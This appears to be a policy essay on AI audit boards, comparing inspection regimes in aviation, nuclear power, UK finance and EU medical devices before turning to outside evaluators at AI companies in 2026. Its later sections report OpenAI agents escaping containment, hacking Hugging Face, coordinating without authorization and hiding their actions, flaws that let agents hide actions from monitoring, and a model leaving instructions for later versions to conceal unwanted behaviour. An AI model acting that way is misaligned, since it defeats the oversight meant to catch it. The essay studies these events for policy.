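*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that this is a reason to create a board soon. It says that publishing more standards without a board does harm, because they multiply, contradict each other and fall behind the technology. A permanent board would keep revising the standards, and would cover how a company develops its models as well as the finished product.

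One objection is that a board can't set standards based on knowledge that nobody has. If no one can yet tell whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, the board will either write a vague standard or make today's weak tests official. Experts may also disagree about what to measure. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) gives the example of fairness, which researchers define mathematically in several different ways.

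Official standards can also discourage auditors from doing more than the minimum. The same paper warns that auditors under New York's hiring law have an incentive to meet only the minimum rules on independence, whether or not those rules are good enough. Christina Ho makes a similar complaint about the PCAOB, saying its new standards made auditors document more steps even when the steps added little. After an accident, an AI company could point to a completed checklist and claim it had done everything required.

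These objections are strongest for adequacy assessments. A board could start with rules that need less new science, such as those on which records a company must keep, who may not audit it, and what counts as a release. An accountant can trace a sale to an invoice and a bank payment because companies routinely keep both, but an AI company may have no reliable record of who approved a launch or which version its staff tested. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late.

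The other big difference is the size of the market. The PCAOB oversees roughly 1,500 audit firms, although the four largest firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market's value. If the Commerce Department licensed AI auditors, as proposed, it would have only a handful to oversee, and expelling one would be much harder than it is for the PCAOB to expel a small firm.

Deficiency rates would also mean little for AI auditors with few clients. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025, enough to notice a large change from one year to the next. An AI auditor with three clients could go from 0% to 33% because of one bad audit. Staffing is just as hard to compare, because the 480 people that Williams considered the minimum would be a large share of everyone who specializes in testing frontier AI for safety.

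But an AI board would need far fewer inspectors, since it might have only five or ten audits to check each year. It wouldn't have to pick a sample and keep the list secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could have a separate auditor, with the same access, repeat an audit. This would be much closer to Gujarat's back-checks than reading the first auditor's file. With so few audits, the board could do this for the most important claims at every company. It could also choose the second auditor itself, even if Congress let the company choose the first.

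## Who appoints inspectors in aviation, nuclear power, banking and medical devices

The PCAOB supervises auditors that the audited companies choose. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, British financial firms and European medical devices use other arrangements. The inspector may work for the manufacturer, the government or a private firm that both accept.

| | Aircraft (US) | Nuclear plants (US) | Financial firms (UK) | Medical devices (EU) |
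|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The manufacturer's employees, acting for the regulator | The regulator's employees | A private "skilled person" | A private "notified body" |
| Who selects | The manufacturer, now with the regulator's approval | The regulator | Usually the firm, with the regulator's approval; sometimes the regulator | The manufacturer, from a list of bodies that governments have approved |
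| Who pays | The manufacturer | The plant, through fees | The firm | The manufacturer |
| Who receives the findings | The regulator, though Boeing's staff sometimes told only Boeing | The regulator | The regulator and the firm | The manufacturer; regulators learn of certificates and refusals |
| Documented case | 737 MAX | Davis-Besse | Royal Bank of Scotland | PIP breast implants |

### Aviation: inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

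The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Congress requires the agency to run a program that passes some of this work to manufacturers, Good Morning America reported. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives act on the FAA's behalf to check whether a design meets its rules. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual company engineers, who reported to it directly, but the newer program let Boeing choose the representatives.

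Delegation has advantages. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft far better than an outside inspector could, and the FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself. Flying also became much safer during the decades when the agency relied on company engineers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty sensor reading caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors from the congressional investigation, including "conflicted representation," Boeing's influence over the FAA, and its haste to compete with a new Airbus model.

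The investigators found several cases in which authorized representatives failed to give the FAA important safety information, according to a passage quoted by AirInsight. Business Jet Traveler reported that in 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but never passed them to the agency, and that the design did not change enough to address them. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, discussed in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

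The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and a bipartisan report might have been less critical. But the FAA also suspected undue pressure on these employees, and sent Boeing letters of investigation about it in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). Sometimes the job itself created a conflict of interest. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an engineer who had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass the same tests.

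Government employees sometimes gave in to the pressure too. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing," according to the House report quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). If the FAA had done all the checking itself, the same managers could still have overruled the result.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects. These people can speak to the agency directly, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must itself examine the assumptions behind critical design features before delegating work on those features.

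Boeing still pays the representatives. An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furloughs.

A government short of AI experts might be tempted to copy the FAA's arrangement and let a company's safety team certify the company's own models, since AI companies employ so many of the experts. The 737 MAX case suggests that the team would at least need its own channel to the regulator, and that someone outside the company should control its members' pay and careers.

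### Nuclear power: the plant pays but can't choose

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own employees, called resident inspectors, at nuclear plants. Its predecessor began a pilot in 1974, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up the program's expansion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. By 1981 every operating plant site had resident inspectors, and most plants now have two.

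The nuclear industry covers much of the cost of inspections through annual fees and fees for specific work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills each plant for the time inspectors spend working there. A plant can't pick a friendlier inspector or refuse to pay a strict one, so paying the fees gives it little influence over any particular finding.

The plant still benefits from shorter inspections and can press for them politically. In 2026 the NRC approved changes that cut safety inspection resources by about 38% and security inspection resources by 50%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The commission was carrying out executive orders from President Trump. Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane feared political influence on the regulator, Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*.

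The NRC argues that the changes make its reports clearer by reducing the number of findings with very low safety significance. Plants will also keep at least two resident inspectors (American Nuclear Society, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). It is too early to know whether safety will suffer. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter questioning whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of all its reforms.

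#### Keeping inspectors at a distance

Resident inspectors spend years among the people they inspect and usually live nearby. The NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors (NRC, 2022). They could stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* adds further checks:

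- Resident inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.
- A manager watches each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable. Managers also consider whether the inspector verifies what the plant reports.
- Managers record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review.

The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. Including antagonism is useful because an inspector who has quarreled with a plant's managers may exaggerate minor problems. The inspectors' own managers also ask the plant for its opinion of them, which could expose a bully but could also let a company complain about a strict inspector.

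These rules make staffing harder. The NRC (1997) weighed objectivity against experience when it considered how long inspectors should stay. In September 2025 the commission approved raising the limit from seven years to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memo by its secretary (Safford, 2025). Seven resident offices fell below 90% of full staffing that year. The NRC also missed its target for sending inspectors to other sites, which it blamed on the government shutdown.

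Embedded evaluators at AI companies would need similar safeguards, and the shortage of qualified people would be worse. Rotating evaluators among companies would spread their experience, but each move would put someone who knows one company's secrets in detail inside a rival. They would therefore need strict confidentiality rules as well as limits on how long they stay at each company.

#### The hole at Davis-Besse

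In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant.

The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the corrosion grew. In late 2001, its staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so the same part of the reactor could be checked for cracks, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency did so largely to reduce the cost to the plant's owner.

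So government employees whom the plant had not chosen missed a serious problem, and their agency was still reluctant to impose a costly shutdown. An AI regulator might similarly hesitate to delay a model worth billions of dollars. Inspectors do find some problems. An anonymous NRC employee told Nilsen that they had "found stuff the plants did not find," including significant safety problems, but the article gives no details.

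### British finance: a reviewer the regulator can veto

Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act lets regulators require an independent report on a firm that worries them. A "skilled person," usually a consultancy, accounting firm or law firm, writes it. The regulator can approve the firm's nominee or appoint someone directly, and the firm pays in either case.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used this power in 31 cases in the year to March 2026. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* shows that the firm appointed the reviewer in 26 of them and the FCA in five. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews. The FCA sets the scope of every review, so a firm that picks its own reviewer can't steer the review away from an awkward topic.

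The 19 reviews that ended that year cost £47.6 million in total, an average of £2.5 million each. But three reviews in insurance cost £624,784, or about £208,000 each, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). A frontier AI company could easily afford even the higher average.

The veto limits a firm's ability to find a lenient reviewer, but it may not remove the reviewer's hope of future work. Just 11 firms carried out all 31 reviews, and such consultancies often sell advice to the same financial companies. The FCA could reject a nominee with too many ties to the firm, or appoint the reviewer itself. The FCA's figures give only the numbers, subjects and costs of reviews, so they don't show whether reviewers write harsher reports when the FCA appoints them.

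The best-known section 166 review concerned the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling small businesses. In 2016 the reviewer, Promontory Financial Group, reported widespread inappropriate treatment. The FCA published only summaries, and a parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018. A few months later the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank, because its powers did not cover most of this lending.

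The reviewer had found the problem and told the regulator, but the affected businesses waited more than a year to read the full findings, and the bank faced no penalty from the FCA. A law that sends AI audits to a federal agency should specify what the agency can do when an audit finds problems and when other people can read the report.

Section 166 reviews also differ from annual audits in that the regulator orders them when it has a concern or needs more analysis. This saves money but depends on someone noticing a problem. Such reviews could work well as an addition to routine AI audits. If an annual audit raised doubts about whether a company had really tested its latest model for hacking ability, the agency could order a second, narrower review and choose the reviewer.

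### Medical devices: stricter licensing and a long queue

In the European Union, private organizations called notified bodies certify that medical devices comply with the law. National governments designate them, which works much like a license. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body.

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received its implants by the time French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or the implants themselves.

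In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to do these things, or to make surprise visits, unless they had evidence that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland has said that PIP deceived it too. Perhaps a body that PIP had not chosen would have been more suspicious, but a neutral appointer would not have helped much if the assigned body had also announced its visits and not examined the records. This is a weakness in the standard for auditors, and fixing it would probably be cheaper than changing who appoints them.

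The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, fixed much of this. Notified bodies must now make surprise visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor generally can't work on the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, but it's harder to shop for a lenient one because they can't apply to two at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals.

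Notified bodies had to qualify again under the new rules. Only 18 had done so by 2020 and 25 by 2021, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022) reported that more than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024, while pending applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one. The EU responded by postponing the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, according to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide (2026).

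There are now 53 notified bodies, but the delays continue. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) counted 32,898 applications and 18,010 certificates by the end of February 2026. The gap is only a rough measure of the queue, because some applications are only for changes to an existing certificate, and one application can produce several certificates.

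Of the certification bodies that had certified a manufacturer's quality system, 62% typically took 13 to 18 months after signing the contract. Certificates that also covered a product took longer. Manufacturers caused some of the delay. Only 14 of 52 bodies found that more than half of the submissions they received were complete, and an earlier survey found that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the processing time, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025).

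The rules also affected which devices patients could get. More than half of the EU's device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the new regulations, according to a study for the European Commission described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued in 2025*. Some of the dropped products may have been unsafe or little used, but others were presumably useful.

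Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the medical device industry, so a queue for AI auditors would be shorter, but each month of delay would do more harm. A model that is the best in the world when an 18-month review begins may no longer count as "frontier" under Brundage and colleagues' definition when the review ends. Congress would have to let companies release models before the audit was finished, make them wait, or extend the deadline as the EU did. It could avoid some of the delay by licensing enough auditors before audits became compulsory.

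### What case histories can't prove

Readers could easily use these histories to support a conclusion they already prefer, citing the 737 MAX and PIP if they distrust companies or Davis-Besse if they distrust regulators.

We can't tell from these histories how often each arrangement fails. Suppose company-appointed inspectors miss a deadly problem once in 100 approvals, and government inspectors once in 10,000. After enough approvals, both systems will have had a famous disaster, and the two investigations may be equally damning. Investigators also spend years on disasters, but almost nobody writes about it when an authorized representative refuses to approve an unsafe part.

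Comparing industries doesn't isolate the effect of who appoints the inspector, because the industries differ in many other ways. A badly designed aircraft may crash within months, while an implant with the wrong filling can go unnoticed for a decade. The reforms that followed don't isolate the effect either, because each changed several things at once. The 2020 aviation act changed appointments, disclosure and delegation, and the EU's new rules changed visits, records and licensing.

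The histories are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how likely it is. Davis-Besse shows that an inspector the company didn't choose can miss a serious problem, and PIP shows that a government license doesn't guarantee a careful inspection. Estimating how likely these failures are under each arrangement requires experiments like the one in Gujarat, or records that cover many inspections.

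### A three-step rule from nine industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, tried to compare industries more systematically. They studied nine auditing systems:

- the certification of civil aircraft
- the authorization of radio devices
- the approval of medical software
- audits of public companies' annual reports
- the monitoring of risk in financial securities
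- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at defense contractors and in the power grid, as three separate cases
- the EU's audits of large online platforms

All but the last are American. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then rated the industry on factors such as how much harm an accident could do to outsiders and how concentrated the market is. Public bodies tended to do more of the work in dangerous, concentrated industries with sensitive information. Public bodies were heavily involved at every stage in aviation, while private parties did most of the checks on radio devices.

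From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule for deciding who should audit AI.

1. Ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor needs secret information. A critical audit needs an independent auditor.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them. If there are many audits to do and none requires sensitive information, private auditors may be the better choice.
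3. Choose the type of auditor that fits those answers. It could be a public body, a private auditor whom a public body appoints, or one whom the company selects.

If a company has promised to test each model's hacking ability before release, a private auditor under public supervision could check the model's score on a standard set of tasks, because this reveals little that is secret. Testing whether an expert with access to the model's internal workings could make it far more dangerous is a critical audit, because the results might help an attacker. Stein and colleagues would have government testers do that work directly, perhaps with outside specialists whom the government appoints. They would leave most audits of a company's management and security to a private market under public oversight.

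Stein and colleagues' recommendation is sensible, but the cases give it only modest support. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine systems works, or show that one factor causes another. They assume that an audit system works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry. Governments often take over inspections after a disaster, so dangerous industries would tend to have public inspectors even if they were no better than private ones.

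In aviation, an agency may have a large formal role while the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking, as happened with the 737 MAX. Anyone copying the aviation model for AI would have to decide whether to copy that delegation too.

The ratings also leave it unclear where AI belongs. On a scale from 1 to 3, accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while Stein and colleagues gave advanced AI a range from 1.7 to 2.86. Policymakers who think catastrophic AI risks are likely will therefore reach a different answer using the three steps than those who don't.

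If AI does belong near the top, Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit it. They based this partly on scaling other agencies' staff to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. This method gives 100 to 200 people if medical devices are the model, 600 to 900 if aviation is, and 1,250 to 2,000 if nuclear cybersecurity is, although only about 40 people do the nuclear work. They call these figures rough, and the wide range supports that.

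Even the lower figures would require a large share of the field's specialists. Stein and colleagues suggest that the public body handle sudden increases in demand by keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with contracts agreed in advance so that it can appoint them quickly.

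## Outside evaluators at AI companies so far

Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies mostly depend on an invitation, unlike nuclear inspectors, who have a legal right to enter plants. The AI company decides whom to let in, what to show them and for how long, and it can decide differently next time. During 2026 several companies promised to open up further, and OpenAI's dealings with its evaluators give some idea of how such promises work out.

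### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems.
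2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator," who also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Of the five choices that make up an auditor's independence, the accord clearly settles only whom the auditor reports to, which is the board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the audited firms would largely write the rules for their own audits. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. The phrase "partner with" suggests that the company will. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no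 single testing method. The auditing clauses don't mention payment or require a company to show the findings to the public or a federal agency.

The external auditor also has a narrow job, which is to check whether the controls are "operating as intended." This is closer to a compliance audit than to an assessment of whether the controls are adequate. Suppose a company intends its monitoring software to review one in every thousand actions its AI agents take. If the software does that, the control is operating as intended, even if an agent could do serious damage in the other 999.

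Trump called the accord "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time." Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, but its task is to coordinate federal policy and write a report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

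The law firm also warns that the companies' meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A public body that wrote the standards would avoid that problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on them among themselves.

### The promise of employee-like access

Until recently, most outside evaluators received a model and tested it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to examine, among other things, whether the model could carry out long tasks alone, deceive its overseers or help with cyberattacks.

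Evaluators can learn a lot about a model from tests like these, but to check the company's conduct they also need to see its records and talk to its staff.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic and called for slower development of advanced models. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same with evaluators, who he said would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

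METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, later said that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. This is a demanding standard, because an employee can usually read old discussions, ask a colleague why a test failed, and follow up on the answer without first negotiating a new agreement.

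Companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters story in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The concern is legitimate, and the risk is greater because Anthropic and OpenAI are both turning to the same few small groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

A month after the pledges, nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Most of the evaluators are nonprofits. The article quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that the field needs "a viable business model."

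### Six days after the Hugging Face attack

Before Altman made his promise, OpenAI had let outside researchers investigate one incident. In July 2026, its agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI software company. The agents also communicated with each other without authorization and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI then allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine its internal records of the incident. METR refused payment for the work.

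The team consisted of two people from METR and one from Redwood. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Together, the three spent at most 18 working days on site.

The reviewers did not have enough time to read everything and wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents," whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said afterward that these agents often left out key details, got things wrong or sounded overconfident. He also said the field lacks good methods for understanding what a group of AI agents is doing and why.

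OpenAI could have eased the first of these limitations by giving the team several more weeks or by letting in more people. More access would have done little about the second, because nobody yet has a reliable way to work out the aims of many agents acting together. An auditor appointed by a federal agency would have had the same problem.

The public still learned a good deal from the review. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the reviewers, credits METR with revealing the scale of the attack. But the reviewers investigated only one incident, and OpenAI controlled the invitation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If the number is roughly right, an auditor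 with a standing right to incident records could have examined many more cases.

### What two researchers found in three weeks

METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Each sent one researcher, and the work lasted from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

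They found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions.

This is good evidence that deep access is useful. An outsider who could only send questions to a finished model would probably never have learned how the monitoring system worked, let alone how to evade it. The work also took two people only about three weeks, which is encouraging in a field with so few specialists.

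OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI told the two researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they hadn't verified this. They could check with little effort by returning for a few days and trying the same tricks again. They reviewed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so parts of the report were probably out of date before anyone outside the company read the summary.

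OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping much of the report confidential, since a full description of an unpatched flaw could help someone exploit it. That reason weakens once a company has fixed the flaw. One possible rule would require publication of the full finding after a set period, unless the company could show a neutral party that releasing it was still dangerous. Software security researchers commonly work to deadlines like this.

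### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces his post.

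Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denied doing so. Wang didn't describe her own exit that way, but she warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its investigation confirmed that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization and that it had fired no one for raising safety concerns. In a public letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to bringing in evaluators, according to KJZZ's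 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In both accounts, contact with outside evaluators seems to have been part of the reason OpenAI acted. The accounts differ on whether that contact broke the rules, whether there was other misconduct, and whether OpenAI would have treated quieter employees the same way. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would settle this, possibly for good privacy or legal reasons, so an outsider can't responsibly decide who is right.

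The effect on other employees depends much less on who is right. If an engineer doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job, the safe choice is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear he describes would be a natural response.

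One objection to having auditors report to a federal agency is that employees would become guarded. But employees at OpenAI may have become guarded even with evaluators who had no duty to report to an agency, so keeping the government out doesn't guarantee candor. A written list of what staff may tell an auditor would help, as would a law against punishing employees who answer an auditor's questions in good faith. Under such a law, companies could still discipline someone who sent trade secrets to a competitor.

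### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors for the first phase of its program. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcement at length, along with statements from the assessors, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | Four months; OpenAI can withhold material |
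| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehavior | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Six weeks; no public results on models that only staff use |
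| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a company trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misbehavior METR had proposed in October. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider review of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

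Apollo is sending six people, and The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that the start date was still unknown. If they all work full time, they will have something like 500 working days, a huge improvement on the 18 that the Hugging Face reviewers had on site. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's safeguards.
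- Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

According to The Geek, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions during training that told later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behavior from users.

The third claim shows why the details of access matter. If staff had run a million sessions with OpenAI's agents and ten contained an attempt at subversion, Apollo would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of those ten by reading a random thousand sessions. It would do far better if it could search all the records and choose where to look. A finding of no attempts therefore means little unless Apollo also reports how much it could search.

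#### What nobody is checking

None of the four assessors will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, so the program includes no compliance audit. An assessor might still find a broken commitment by chance.

Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is meant to include information on how test results affect decisions to release models, which could show whether a bad result ever delays a launch.

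The lack of a compliance audit is odd, because that is the easier kind of audit to do. OpenAI said the program supports its commitments under the White House Accord, but the accord's test is whether a company's controls are working as intended. The monitoring review with METR would address that most directly, and it is the only review whose scope is still being negotiated.

#### Whom the assessors can talk to

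OpenAI must approve in advance which of its employees Apollo can speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR story published by WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

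Employees write things on Slack that they would not put in a document for an auditor. An evaluator could learn more from a message such as "can we ship before the test finishes?" than from the final test report. But Slack also contains gossip, personal matters and many secrets unrelated to safety, so unrestricted access would be a lot to ask of OpenAI. The company could give evaluators access to the safety and launch channels, or let them run searches under supervision.

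The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. It protects against stray leaks, but it also means that an employee who has found a problem and thinks managers are hiding it can't tell Apollo without managers finding out. After the October dismissals, few people are likely to try. Assessors could at least have a confidential channel for safety concerns. OpenAI would later learn what the concern was, but not who raised it.

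OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. It also said, correctly, that there are no settled standards for embedded evaluations. All three fired researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment. Mother Jones was similarly harsh, though its parent organization is suing OpenAI. Even thezvi, who calls the choice of assessors good and the work valuable, concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's.

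#### What they can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot because Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

An unfavorable finding will often contain confidential details. If Apollo discovers that a certain trick makes a model's reasoning unreadable, OpenAI could sincerely call the trick a security risk and also be relieved to have it left out of the report. Someone without a stake in the outcome should settle such disputes.

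Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, and OpenAI declines to confirm this. If Apollo can see the logs for that weekend, it can publish the finding anyway. Otherwise, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits what Apollo can conclude.

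The rule has some merit, because engineers misremember and a false accusation could do serious damage. Financial auditors don't publish a clerk's claims without checking them either, but they can demand the records that would show whether the clerk was right. Apollo depends on what OpenAI agrees to provide, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible.

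Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks less like an audit than the others. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. This work might reduce risk more than an audit would, but it makes Goodfire a supplier, so it shouldn't count toward a requirement for independent assessment.

### Conflicts that remain without a fee

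METR removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for the Hugging Face review, but an evaluator that takes no money from a company can still lose a lot by offending it.

Access to the next model matters most. Some researchers may worry more about losing it than about losing a fee, since many took the job because they think the work is urgent.

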